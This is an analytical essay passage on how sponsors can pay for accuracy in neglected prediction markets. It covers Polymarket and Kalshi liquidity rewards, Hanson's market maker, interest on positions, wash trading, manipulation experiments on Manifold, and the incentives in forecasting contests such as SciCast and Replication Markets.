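| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
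|---|---|---|
| How often it checks the offers | Once a minute | Once a second |
| Traders who offer only to buy or only to sell | Count for a third as much, or nothing if the price is below 10% or above 90% | Count in full, but only while both sides of the market reach the target |
| Who pays | Polymarket and outside sponsors | Kalshi, $1 to $1,000 per market per day |
| Smallest payout | $1 | $1 for each market's programme |

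Neither formula depends on the outcome. Someone who keeps offers at 49 and 51 cents earns the same reward whether the right probability is 50% or 80%. Accuracy matters only because a researcher who knows better will accept the offers, and the market maker will lose money. The reward has to be large enough to cover those losses. If no researcher turns up, the market maker keeps all of it. Under Hanson's rule, by contrast, a market where nobody trades costs the sponsor nothing.

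It is also hard to know how large the reward should be. Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program* uses auctions in which market makers state the smallest reward they would accept for meeting the requirements for a series of markets.

In February 2026 Polymarket began letting users add to the rewards on any market. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* gives the example of a sponsor who deposits $1,000 with a daily limit of $100. The money lasts ten days and the sponsor gets none of it back. One user put about $70,000 into a market on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027, apparently by accident. Polymarket then added a way to cancel a sponsorship, according to *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026).

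Rewards can vary widely between markets. Struct's *Markets with Rewards* listed about $5,172 a day in rewards for a baseball game between the Athletics and the Yankees in April 2026. A market on whether Ron DeSantis would be the Republican presidential candidate in 2028 had $1 a day and no sponsors. Both were among the 25 busiest markets with rewards, so the comparison doesn't show what quieter markets received.

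### Paying for speed instead of research

A standing offer pays anyone who accepts it with better information, including someone who just read the news first. Suppose the researcher in the $778 example has moved the price to 80%, and trading continues until an official figure settles the question. The first person to see the figure can buy the winning contracts until they cost almost $1, earning $174 if the answer is yes and $1,252 if it is no. On average, that person earns $389 without doing any research, which is 72% of the sponsor's $539 loss. The remaining $150 is the researcher's expected profit.

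The sponsor can avoid this by closing the market before the figure comes out. That works for a single announcement, but the CDC updates the whooping cough count every week, and each update gives the fastest reader another chance to profit. The sponsor can also reduce liquidity over time. In *Futarchy Liquidity Details*, Hanson suggests that this can make sense in markets meant to guide decisions once the right choice has become clearer, because further information is then worth less to the sponsor.

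On an order book, market makers lose this money. To protect themselves, they withdraw offers before expected news or widen the gap between their buying and selling prices. Polymarket delays incoming trades in some markets, which gives market makers a moment to withdraw outdated offers. Once a sports match has started, an offer earns rewards only after it has stood for as long as the delay, so market makers can't collect rewards for offers that nobody had time to accept.

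Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, argues that subsidies and professional market makers may give better prices on ordinary days while slow traders still do badly when news breaks. Dalen illustrates this with 320 simulated markets, but built the effects into the simulation, so the results aren't evidence about real exchanges. A researcher who can trade on a quiet day may have little to fear from faster traders.

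### Interest on money that has to wait

A market also has to compensate traders for tying up their money on questions that are slow to settle. At 3.5% a year, the researcher's $713 would earn about $134 in a savings account over five years. If the question takes that long and the exchange pays no interest, the lost interest offsets almost all of the $150 expected profit.

Waiting for a payout also affects prices. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) describes an earlier market on whether Jesus would return in 2025. A gain of 5.5% over a year means "no" cost about 95 cents, so the price implied roughly a 5% chance. Few people betting against it can have thought the chance was that high, but correcting the price further would have earned them little more than a savings account.

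Kalshi now pays customers 3.50% a year on cash and open positions if their average monthly balance is at least $250. In July 2026 Interactive Brokers, which also offers these contracts, was paying 3.13% on the value of some of them. Polymarket was paying 4.00% in March 2026, but only on 13 events, including the 2028 presidential election and a ceasefire in Ukraine. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, a blog post, calls Kalshi's decision to pay interest a big deal because it removes one of the main drawbacks of betting on distant events. But the interest doesn't pay for research, since someone who buys contracts at random earns the same rate.

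### Other ways to spend a subsidy

A sponsor can also usefully pay for things other than liquidity, such as carefully written rules, prompt payouts and the removal of fees. If a question proves impossible to settle and the exchange returns everyone's stakes, the sponsor could compensate traders for their time and for the months they went without their money.

A sponsor can also act as the market maker itself. For example, it could offer to buy $500 of contracts at 48 cents and sell $500 at 52, and move both prices by one cent for every $125 traded. A professional market maker would lose less money, but on a neglected question it helps if everyone can see that the sponsor follows a simple rule and will lose money to anyone who is better informed.

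A sponsor can also imitate a noise trader by accepting other people's offers. If it buys 100 contracts at 52 cents and sells 100 at 48, it loses $4 to the market makers. To win this money, they have to offer better prices than their rivals. The sponsor should trade equally in both directions, because a run of purchases would raise the price for reasons unrelated to the event.

Paying people for trading volume is the riskiest approach. Kalshi ran such a programme from September 2025, with a listed end date of 1 September 2026. Someone who accounted for 10% of a market's volume received 10% of its reward pool. Two accounts can collect such a reward by selling the same contracts back and forth. This is called wash trading, and it adds no information about the event.

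In August 2026 staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges in the US, advised exchanges to look for wash trading that exploits their reward programmes. They also objected to unlimited rebates and to payments that guarantee market makers a profit (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026, *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*). A sponsor who promised to cover all of a market maker's losses could face the same objection.

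### Sponsors who wait for each other

Suppose a better forecast of whooping cough would save each of 50 hospitals $100. Together they would save $5,000 from a market that costs at most $539. But no hospital will spend $539 to save $100, and each would prefer the others to pay. Whitaker and Mazlish doubt that charging for access to the market price would work, because a hospital that paid could share it with the others.

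If the hospitals split the cost, each would owe $10.79. Each could promise to pay if the others promise enough to cover the rest. Manifund, a website that raises money for projects, takes pledges this way and returns them if a project misses its minimum goal. No hospital would then pay for a market that never opens. But a hospital that expects the others to reach the goal without it could still pledge nothing.

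One party may have enough at stake to pay the whole subsidy. On Polymarket, this could be a trader who already holds a lot of contracts. Capozzalo and Squiffs describe someone who buys at 50 cents in a quiet market, believing the right price is 75. The trader then sponsors rewards to attract others, hoping they will bring the price up to 75 cents. Selling to them at that price would make a 50% profit, less the cost of the rewards. That profit can pay for research, because the trader has to work out that the market price is wrong before buying.

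The others are at risk because the sponsor may know more than they do. In *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*, van Haaster reports a trader's warning that people who come for the rewards may not realise this. A market maker who collects $100 in rewards could easily lose more than that to a sponsor with inside knowledge.

Whitaker and Mazlish also argue that subsidies are expensive because they have to pay a crowd, while an organisation that hires analysts pays only one team. This is less of a problem with Hanson's rule, because the sponsor's maximum loss doesn't depend on the number of traders. But the traders have to share that money, and if too many expect to share it, none will find the research worthwhile. Hired analysts can also explain their reasoning, whereas a market produces only a price.

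### Sponsored markets on AI's economic effects

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (2026) proposes that AI companies, large technology firms and donors sponsor markets on the future of work. Students choosing a career and governments planning retraining would like to know how many bookkeepers there will be in a few years, but few people now have a financial reason to study one occupation that closely.

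Traders would forecast employment and wages in different occupations one, two and five years ahead. The markets could resolve on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual estimates for about 830 occupations. National employment is too large for a trader to manipulate, whereas someone with a few million dollars could distort the sales of a single product. The contracts wouldn't show how much of any change was due to AI, because nobody can observe what employment would have been without it.

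The proposal favours sponsored rewards over putting up money to trade against, because a sponsor who trades may end up with losing contracts. But the rewards would go to people who post offers, whether or not anyone had studied bookkeepers. The proposal contrasts these markets, where traders would risk their own money, with a Forecasting Research Institute survey that paid economists for their forecasts but gave them little to lose by being wrong. The calculations for Hanson's rule show, however, that having to risk $713 can also keep a good researcher out.

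Nobody knows how much sponsorship would be enough. Andrey Fradkin of Boston University and Ezra Karger, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, have asked for $250,000 on Manifund to spend four months finding out. None of that money would go towards subsidies. They estimate that the full project would cost around $10 million.

Covering employment and wages in all 830 occupations at all three dates would take 4,980 contracts, and $10 million would provide about $2,000 for each. If all of that money went through Hanson's rule and each contract started at 50%, a trader would earn about $560 for research that moves a forecast to 80% or 20%, enough for 11 hours of work at $50 an hour. The trader would also have to tie up about $2,650, in some cases for five years. But a good model of the labour market would help with hundreds of these contracts at once, so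 its builder could earn far more.

Fradkin and Karger are considering whether to exclude employees of leading AI companies. Outsiders might be more willing to trade if they didn't have to bet against insiders, but the prices would then not reflect some of the best information. Fradkin and Karger also accept that the markets may add little to other methods of forecasting. Metaculus already runs a tournament on similar outcomes, with $35,000 in prizes, which could serve as a comparison.

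## What extra liquidity has done to accuracy

A 2023 pilot resembled Fradkin and Karger's plan but had a far smaller budget. Its organiser used a grant to put $6,040 into automated offers on six Polymarket questions. The organiser couldn't legally trade there, so a collaborator from outside the US ran the software.

| Question | Money put in | Gain or loss (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Will Ukraine cut Russia's land route to Crimea before November? | $2,960 | −$2,942 |
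| Is a claimed room-temperature superconductor real? | $1,210 | −$938 |
| Will North Korea test a nuclear weapon? | $805 | −$454 |
| Will there be a military intervention in Niger? | $455 | −$28 |
| Will Russia and Ukraine declare a ceasefire by the end of the year? | $305 | −$41 |
| Does GPT-4 have at least 500 billion parameters? | $305 | +$11 |
| Total | $6,040 | −$4,391 |

The losses count unsettled contracts at their price when the organiser wrote up the results. By then the offers had led directly to $76,292 of trading. The organiser reported this as $17.37 of volume for each dollar of liquidity, but that is the volume per dollar lost, and the volume per dollar put in was $12.63.

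Neither figure shows whether the forecasts got better. The organiser didn't measure accuracy, and six questions would have been too few to show a difference. A subsidy is supposed to go to people who improve on the current price, so the loss isn't a bad sign in itself, and $4,391 would pay for 88 hours of research at $50 an hour. But two-thirds of it was lost on the Crimea question, when Ukraine's counter-offensive was in the news every day. Someone who read the news quickly could have taken that money as easily as someone who had studied the front line.

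The organiser concluded that automated offers work well for following a fast-moving story, though they lose a lot when the price jumps. The organiser thought automated offers were a poor choice for research on a slowly changing question, and suggested hiring a trader to post large offers at regular intervals instead.

Getting dull questions listed was also hard. Polymarket published three questions at the organiser's request, but its managers came to prefer questions that would settle quickly and might go viral. Questions about Libyan elections and an Iranian nuclear deal had contracts created but never appeared on the site. The organiser thought a larger subsidy might have changed the managers' minds.

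### Busier markets and easier questions

Higher trading volume seems to improve accuracy, judging by Polymarket's own figures. Its average Brier score is 0.09 for markets with up to $10,000 of trading and 0.02 for those with more than $1 million.

The large Polymarket markets that Mancino and colleagues studied follow the same pattern. A week before resolution, the price was off by more than 25 percentage points in 11% of the markets with the most attention and 29% of the rest. The averages imply a typical error of 8.4 points in the first group and 17.9 in the second.

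Differences in difficulty could produce that gap even if liquidity had no effect. Suppose traders price every market in two groups perfectly. In the first group, 90% of the markets are near-certainties priced at 98% and 10% are toss-ups priced at 50%. In the second, 70% are near-certainties and 30% are toss-ups. A correct price of 98% misses by 3.9 points on average, since it is off by 2 points 98% of the time and by 98 points the other 2%. A correct price of 50% always misses by 50. The average miss is therefore 8.5 points in the first group and 17.7 in the second, almost exactly the gap on Polymarket.

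Counting dollars instead of markets reverses the result. Markets that were far off held 35% of the money in the high-attention group and 27% in the other group. The main reason is the 2024 US presidential election. A week before the vote, Polymarket gave Donald Trump a 67% chance of winning. Trump won, so the price missed by 33 points and counts as far off, although 67% may have been a good forecast.

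The ranking by attention also includes trading in the final week, after the price that Mancino and colleagues judged for accuracy. If people trade heavily in a market once its answer is nearly certain, the market will look both busy and accurate, even though the trading didn't cause the accuracy.

### Where more trading went with better forecasts, and where it didn't

Schwarz, in Asterisk, tries to limit the effect of differences in difficulty by comparing similar markets on the same exchange over time. On both Kalshi and Polymarket, higher volume went with higher accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, which made up about a quarter of the sample. Schwarz found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets.

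Schwarz suggests that the busiest short markets may be on entertaining topics that attract poorly informed traders, or that a few people betting thousands of dollars each may account for much of the volume. For long markets, one possible explanation is that a price can go out of date when nobody trades for weeks. That would encourage sponsors of slow questions, but the long markets that attract the most money may be easier to forecast anyway.

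The evidence from the markets that Schwarz considers useful is also ambiguous. Their accuracy improved until early 2025 and then stopped improving. Their median volume has fallen from $81,000 around the 2024 election to $42,000. This is consistent with volume helping accuracy, but accuracy kept improving for a while after volume stopped growing.

Qin and Yang's result looks like the opposite. In 1,019 resolved Polymarket markets, those with a wider spread (the gap between buying and selling prices) had lower (better) Brier scores. Each extra cent in their measure of the spread was associated with a score about 0.04 lower, and the number of trades made no difference. They think specialised markets have wide spreads and attract people who know the subject, while popular ones attract noise traders. They don't conclude that expensive trading improves forecasts. Their explanation is a reasonable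 guess, but they didn't observe what traders knew.

They also checked whether large early trades carried information. The first large trades in a market, of at least $100, were on the winning side 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for all trades. The difference is small, but the test is crude because it ignores the price. Someone who pays 10 cents for a contract with a 20% chance of winning has made a good trade but will usually lose.

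*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examines trade size on Kalshi. In political markets, prices tended to be too close to 50%, especially for large trades. Going by the slope of Le's fitted curves alone, when contracts traded at 70 cents, the event happened about 73% of the time for single-contract trades and about 81% of the time for trades of more than 100 contracts. The large trades therefore took place at less accurate prices, but Le doesn't claim that they made the prices worse, and the pattern wasn't reliable on Polymarket.

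Comparisons between exchanges also conflict. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 US elections. Markets on PredictIt, a smaller exchange that limits how much each person can bet, predicted outcomes correctly more often than those on Kalshi (78%) or Polymarket (67%). But the exchanges listed different questions, and this measure counts a correct forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%.

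*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares exchanges' prices on the same questions. Polymarket had a lower average Brier score than Kalshi in all seven swing states of the 2024 presidential election. Trump won all seven, so an exchange whose prices leaned further towards him would have scored better in every state, which makes the result weaker evidence of accuracy.

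The same paper finds that Kalshi's markets on individual seats in the House of Representatives were less accurate, and attributes this to their low volume. Low volume may be the cause, but those markets were also open for only six days, which gave traders little time to study a district.

### Trying to isolate the effect of liquidity

In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008), Tetlock tried harder to separate cause from effect. The data came from TradeSports, an exchange where people bet on sports and financial markets. A program recorded prices and standing offers there about every half-hour for more than three years. Tetlock used only contracts that settled within a day, such as whether the Dow Jones index would close at least 50 points higher.

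Tetlock first checked for a common error in betting markets, in which bets on unlikely outcomes cost too much and bets on likely ones too little. The error was about as large in liquid markets as in illiquid ones, whether he measured liquidity by the bid-ask spread, the number of standing offers or the volume of trading.

Tetlock then asked whether liquidity made prices more informative. Simply comparing liquid and illiquid periods could mislead, because people withdraw their offers when they expect news. Illiquid periods might therefore come just before prices improve without causing the improvement. He avoided this problem by using activity in unrelated events. A baseball game can't affect the Dow, but it can distract people from trading Dow contracts, which changes the liquidity of those contracts for reasons unrelated to financial news.

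In four of six tests, higher liquidity made prices less informative, and in the other two it had no clear effect. In a typical example, a financial contract with a two-point spread might trade at 75 and one with a four-point spread at 83. Tetlock counts 83 as more informative because it is closer to certainty. This is fair only if both kinds of market are equally well calibrated, which his earlier results suggest they were.

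Outdated offers may explain the result. After a burst of trades during a game or a trading day, people who accepted standing offers made a little over 1% on average at the expense of those who had posted them. Even someone who just copied the direction of the previous trade could make a profit, so prices were adjusting too slowly. Before an event began, the people who posted offers made money instead, and their offers kept uninformed trades from moving the price too far.

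This evidence applies only partly to neglected questions. The contracts lasted one day, so nobody would have spent weeks researching them. Tetlock also excluded markets with spreads above ten points or with hardly any trading. His results therefore cover markets that already worked, and a sponsor of the whooping cough question would want to know whether adding liquidity helps a market with almost no traders.

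*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) uses a simulation to show why a market's starting point could matter. It makes one part of the market's design ideal at a time and scores the result on the paper's own scale. Ideal liquidity adds 0.37 to the score if it comes first and nothing if it comes last, while better information adds 0.09 if first and 0.33 if last. This makes sense because traders can't use what they know if they can't afford to trade, and more liquidity helps little once they can. The simulation can't show how far real markets are from having enough liquidity.

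In another simulation, reported in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) had AI models trade on events either four days or two years away, with and without interest on their contracts. The longer wait made prices less accurate, and paying interest removed about 83% of that effect. On the two-year questions, interest raised the share of wealth the models put into the market from 17% to 62%.

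Because Maresca gave the models the same information at both horizons, the experiment tests whether traders will commit money for two years, not whether they'll do more research. In February 2026, Maresca considered a test on real data impossible because too few long markets had settled since Kalshi and Polymarket started paying interest.

### Moving 817 prices at random

A sponsor can also ask whether anyone would notice a wrong price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 of Manifold's play-money markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought "yes" in the first group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" in the second until it fell by 5, and did nothing in the third.

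Rasooly and Rozzi's trades contained no information, so attentive traders should have reversed them. They recorded every price hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Because they had chosen the groups at random, any lasting price gap between the first two groups had to come from their own trades or from chance.

| Time since the trade | Gap between "yes" and "no" groups | Share of the gap closed |
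|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

After two months, more than half the gap was still there, even though Rasooly and Rozzi included only markets with at least ten traders. The average market had 27. They also left out markets that had opened in the previous week and markets that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency to move by five points. Users could turn 200 units into a $2 donation to charity.

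Prices recovered faster in busier markets. The last column below gives the chance of a difference at least this large if busier and quieter markets behaved alike.

| Kind of market | Share closed in a week | Share closed in other markets | Chance of such a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 4% |
| More traders than the median | 33% | 17% | 6% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 10% |
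| Higher total volume than the median | 31% | 19% | 19% |

Recent trading made the largest difference, more than a market's total volume. For a sponsor, this suggests that past activity is a poor guide to whether anyone is still watching a market. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Rasooly and Rozzi randomised the price changes but not the number of traders or the amount of trading. A market may have more traders because its question is easier to research, which would also make errors easier to spot.

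Traders had very little to gain by correcting these prices. Suppose the right price was 50% and the experiment had pushed it to 55%. Even in the most expensive markets that Rasooly and Rozzi allowed, someone who pushed it back could expect to make only about 10 cents. The same correction would be worth $3.91 in the subsidised market from the earlier example, where the sponsor could lose up to $539. At $50 an hour, $3.91 pays for less than five minutes of work.

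Doubling a market's error roughly quadruples the reward for correcting it. The writer Scott Alexander once spent about $2 to push a Manifold market from 4% to 95%, and it was back at 4% within 40 minutes. A five-point error is less profitable to correct and harder to see. A market can therefore be good at removing absurd prices even though modest errors remain for months.

Traders might also have noticed the changes and mistaken them for information. A person who knows little about the subject may reasonably think that someone who just bought "yes" knew something. Prices recovered faster on questions that were also on Metaculus, which fits this explanation because traders on those questions could compare the price with another forecast. Traders on a neglected question usually have nothing to compare the price with.

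Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, moving prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. The effect again lasted through the six days for which they had complete data. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure. The difference mostly disappeared when they compared only markets with recent trading, so real money may matter less than having active traders.

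A price can recover without anyone having researched the question. Automated traders do much of the trading on Manifold, and a program that bets against every sudden movement would make a market pass this test without using any information about the question. The test is more useful when a market fails it, because a sponsor has little reason to think that people are checking the price carefully if nobody corrects a random five-point error in two months.

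### Trading with oneself

Wash trading can also inflate volume. Estimates of how common it is vary widely, partly because researchers look for different things.

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) examined 6.4 million trades in 600 Polymarket markets. Suspected wash trades made up 0.97% of trading in the median market, 4.5% or more in a tenth of the markets, and 22.2% in the highest. These figures are lower limits because the method detects accounts trading with themselves but misses schemes that pass contracts around several accounts.

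*Whether Is Not When* (2026) uses a method that can detect such groups and finds much more wash trading. The method, from Sirolly and colleagues, starts from the fact that wash traders usually end up holding nothing. It scores each account by how much of its trading was in markets where it later closed its position. It then repeatedly adjusts each account's score towards the scores of the accounts that account traded with, so accounts that mostly trade among themselves and end up with nothing keep high scores. A trade between two high-scoring accounts counts as a wash trade.

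This method flagged 13.8% of the contracts traded in markets on whether something would happen by a given date. The figure may not apply to the rest of Polymarket. It may also include some honest trades between people who often trade with each other, since nobody outside the exchange can confirm who owns the accounts.

If a sponsor had paid for volume in those markets, about $14 of every $100 would have gone to trades like these. The share would probably have risen once people knew that volume earned money. Rewards for standing offers are harder to collect this way, because they don't require a trade.

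Wash trades also weaken the studies that compare volume with accuracy. If some markets have a lot of fake volume, they look busier than they are, and any real benefit from trading becomes harder to detect.

Fees may reduce wash trading, since people who trade with themselves then pay for each trade. Polymarket introduced fees for different subjects between January and March 2026, and Qin and Yang compared markets before and after. Their measure of wash trading, which is based on closed loops of trades between accounts, fell by 0.036 percentage points, though they caution that nobody has checked it against confirmed cases. Their estimate of the spread rose by 0.8 cents, more than doubling the typical 2025 figure. So fees seem to have removed a little fake trading while making honest trading more expensive. Qin and Yang didn't test whether the change affected accuracy.

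### A trial that could settle the question

Nobody seems to have published a trial that subsidised some markets at random and compared their accuracy with the rest. The Polymarket fee study is a before-and-after comparison, but of a charge on trading rather than a reward for liquidity.

Dalen, whose results come from simulated markets, has planned a study using data from real exchanges. It would compare markets before and after they became eligible for rewards, measuring both forecast errors and spreads. It would also repeat the analysis with false starting dates, to check that the method doesn't find effects where there are none. Dalen expects rewards to reduce trading costs more than they improve forecasts. The main difficulty is that exchanges choose which markets to reward. If they pick ones that are about to become popular, the rewards will appear to cause improvements that would have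 happened anyway.

Random assignment avoids this problem, and it has become easier to arrange. The organiser of the 2023 pilot needed a collaborator to run the automated offers, but sponsors can now add rewards to any existing market on Polymarket. A sponsor could list a few hundred quiet markets, toss a coin for each and reward only the ones that come up heads. It could also test subsidies through Hanson's market maker on another randomly chosen group, with the help of a site that runs it.

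The sponsor should score the prices at fixed times after the subsidy begins, such as 30 and 90 days. Scoring them a set number of days before resolution is less reliable, because nobody knows in advance when some questions will settle. The sponsor should also ask a sample of traders how many hours they spent on research. If accuracy improved but nobody did extra research, the subsidy might only have made it easier for people to trade on what they already knew.

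Rewards might also draw traders away from the unsubsidised markets. Those markets would then become less accurate, and the subsidy would look more effective than it was. To limit this, the sponsor could assign rewards at random to whole subjects instead of single questions. It could also check whether trading falls in the subjects without rewards.

The number of questions needed for a trial depends on how much research the subsidy produces. In the earlier example, three hours of work improved the expected Brier score by 0.09. Scores vary a lot by luck, so a trial would need about 110 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. If only a third of the subsidised questions attracted the research, the average improvement would be 0.03, and each group would need about 1,000 questions. Assigning whole subjects to each group, instead of individual questions, would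 raise both numbers.

Subsidies would cost at most about $59,000 for the smaller trial and $539,000 for the larger one, with a Hanson market maker that can lose no more than $539 on each question.

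## Prizes, contests and bounties

A sponsor can announce a prize instead of running a market. A prize is easier to explain and requires paying only a few people. Suppose a sponsor has $10,000 to spend on one question, the forecast starts at 50%, and 20 people enter. As before, three hours of research moves a forecast to 80% or 20%.

| How the sponsor divides $10,000 among 20 entrants | What research adds to one entrant's expected winnings |
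|---|---|
| Up to $500 each, using the Brier score | $45 |
| Up to $500 each, using the two-bet rule | $150 |
| Everything to the best score | $300 |
| Everything to an entrant drawn at random | $0 |

The $300 figure applies if the other 19 entrants do no research, pick a side at random and claim to be certain. Entrants on the right side then split the prize, receiving an average of $1,000 each. Research raises the chance of being on the right side from 50% to 80%.

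A sponsor can also offer a bounty, a reward for delivering a specified piece of work, such as a summary of the evidence on whooping cough. The payment then depends on the quality of the work rather than on the outcome of the question.

### Why a top prize rewards exaggeration

Paying only the best score gives the strongest incentive to do research in this example, but also encourages people to misreport what they find. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two people competing on a single question. One believes the event has an 80% chance and the other says 90%. If the first forecaster says 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen. If they say 95%, they win if it does. Exaggerating worsens their expected Brier score by 0.0225 but, by their own estimate, raises their chance of winning the prize from 20% to 80%.

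Someone with two accounts can do better still by answering 100% from one and 0% from the other. One of those answers is sure to beat every answer in between.

This happens in real contests. Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, built one model of the games and another of what competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that predicting other entrants takes time away from working on the question.

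*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that forecasters can gain by misreporting their beliefs even in a contest with many questions, contrary to what many organisers assume. A weak forecaster exaggerates because they can only win by luck. A forecaster who is far ahead moves towards the others' forecasts to protect the lead.

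In one example, the leader knows that each event has either a 90% or a 10% chance, while everyone else knows nothing and says 50%. With 32 or more questions, the leader is more likely to win by saying 70% and 30%. The gain is tiny, because an honest leader would lose only about one 32-question contest in 1,200, and hedging reduces that to about one in 180,000. Few people would bother, but the contest's sponsor could receive a forecast of 70% from someone who believed 90%.

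Monroe and colleagues also find that two competitors stay close to honest when each thinks they have a chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the events. The researchers expect these conditions to hold in contests with a moderate number of questions, such as tournaments on world politics.

Some exaggeration may be worth tolerating if the prize gets people to work. Stefan Luckner and Christof Weinhardt compared payment schemes in a prediction market on the 2006 football World Cup. One group of traders received a fixed payment, another competed for prizes awarded by rank, and a third was paid according to the value of their holdings. The group competing for prizes produced the most accurate prices, although paying for the value of holdings looks better in theory. This is weak evidence about neglected questions, because it comes from one tournament on a subject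 that people study for fun.

### A lottery that makes honesty pay

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty the single best choice unless it picks the winner partly by chance. Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. With *n* entrants, each one's chance of winning is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (*R* − the average *R* of the other entrants)

where *R* is 1 minus the entrant's Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls according to how they score against the rest.

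In the example with two forecasters, the one who honestly says 80% against a rival's 90% has a 48.5% chance of winning the prize if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. Since they believe the event is 80% likely, they put their overall chance of winning at 50.5%. Saying 95% would reduce that to 49.4%. Like other payments by lottery, this also works for cautious people.

But the lottery also weakens the incentive to do research. In the contest with 20 entrants, research raises a forecaster's chance of winning by 0.45 percentage points. With a $10,000 prize, that is worth $45, the same as research would earn if the sponsor paid everyone by the Brier score. To make the research worth $150, the sponsor needs a prize of $33,333. Even the best forecast can at most double its author's starting chance of winning.

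A sponsor may also want the prize to go to the best forecaster, for example to decide whom to hire. Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough questions, the best forecaster almost always wins, but it can take many. If one entrant researches every question and says 80% or 20%, while a rival always says 50%, it takes about 330 questions for the better forecaster to win 95% of the time. Ranking the two by total score would take about 20 if both reported their true beliefs.

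Honesty is also guaranteed only if the questions are unrelated, so that learning about one wouldn't change a forecaster's view of another. The guarantee wouldn't cover twelve monthly questions about whooping cough, for example.

### Copying the crowd

Contests often show entrants what other people think. Someone can then copy the average forecast and score well without knowing anything about the subject.

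Suppose half the entrants say 90%, half say 50%, and the right probability is 70%. Each group's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). Someone who copies the average, 70%, has an expected score of 0.21, better than any of them. Even when the average isn't exactly right, its Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual scores.

Market prices are also hard to beat. ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems forecast, includes questions taken from prediction markets. *The copier line* uses 423,396 resolved forecasts on those questions to compare each of 527 entries with the market price. It finds that 442 entries (84%) did significantly worse, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons. An entrant who repeated the price would therefore have ranked near the top and told the sponsor nothing new.

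A prize for first place makes copying more harmful to forecasters who have done the research. If a careful forecaster publishes 80%, a rival can say 81% and take the lead whenever the event happens. The careful forecaster's best defence is to wait until just before the deadline to publish, so the sponsor also gets the information late.

The sponsor could hide all forecasts until entries close, though entrants then couldn't build on each other's evidence. It could also pay entrants only for improving on the forecast visible when they entered, as Hanson's market maker does, so that copying it earns nothing.

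### SciCast's three paid rounds

SciCast was a public forecasting site for science and technology that did not pay participants at first. In 2014 it tried three payment schemes. *SciCast Pays Out Big!* explains that many people involved doubted that money would help, because they thought what mattered was whether participants felt engaged.

The first round ran for four weeks from 26 May. Participants could win a profile badge on Wednesdays, a $25 gift card on Fridays, and both on Tuesdays. On each prize day, SciCast picked 60 winning forecasts and comments at random. People had been making fewer than 60 a day, so at first almost anything they posted would win. The gift cards could cost up to $12,000 over the eight days they were offered.

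Accuracy didn't affect the draw. If activity had risen tenfold, each forecast or comment would have been worth about $2.50, and participants would have earned more by posting more. They could also have saved Thursday's forecasts for Friday. Comparing weekdays would then have shown an apparent benefit from paying people, even if total activity hadn't changed.

In the second round, SciCast paid for accuracy but judged it only a few weeks after each trade, which is a poor test for questions that take a long time to resolve. Someone who correctly moves a two-year forecast from 50% to 80% earns little if nobody else has seen the evidence by the time SciCast checks.

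The third round ran from 7 November 2014 to 6 March 2015 and ranked participants by points. The top 15 would each receive $2,250 in gift cards and the next 135 would each receive $225. The organisers gave the total as $86,000, though these prizes add up to $64,125. Someone in 16th place could gain $2,025 by moving up one position, and so had a good reason to gamble, whereas someone in 80th place had almost none.

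About half the questions were eligible at any one time, and the organisers hoped to compare accuracy on those questions with accuracy on the rest. They don't seem to have published that comparison, or any measured results from the two earlier rounds. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because participants may have neglected the ineligible questions to work on the ones that paid.

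### Three thousand claims in ten rounds

Replication Markets was much larger and did produce results. It was part of SCORE, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme that funded ways of judging whether social science findings are reliable. Participants forecast whether a finding would hold up if other researchers repeated the study with new data.

From August 2019 the project put 3,000 claims through ten rounds, each with a week of surveys followed by two weeks of trading. One participant, Alvaro de Menard, came first in three of the survey rounds and six of the market rounds. Menard reported skimming 2,578 papers to do this, for about two and a half minutes each, or 107 hours in total.

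Reading that quickly isn't necessarily careless. The organisers had already picked out one statistical claim from each paper and summarised the evidence for it, so participants didn't have to look for it. Menard could also ignore many of a paper's faults, because a result may still replicate even if the paper's explanation for it is badly mistaken. But winning so often at that speed suggests that reading for longer gave rivals little advantage.

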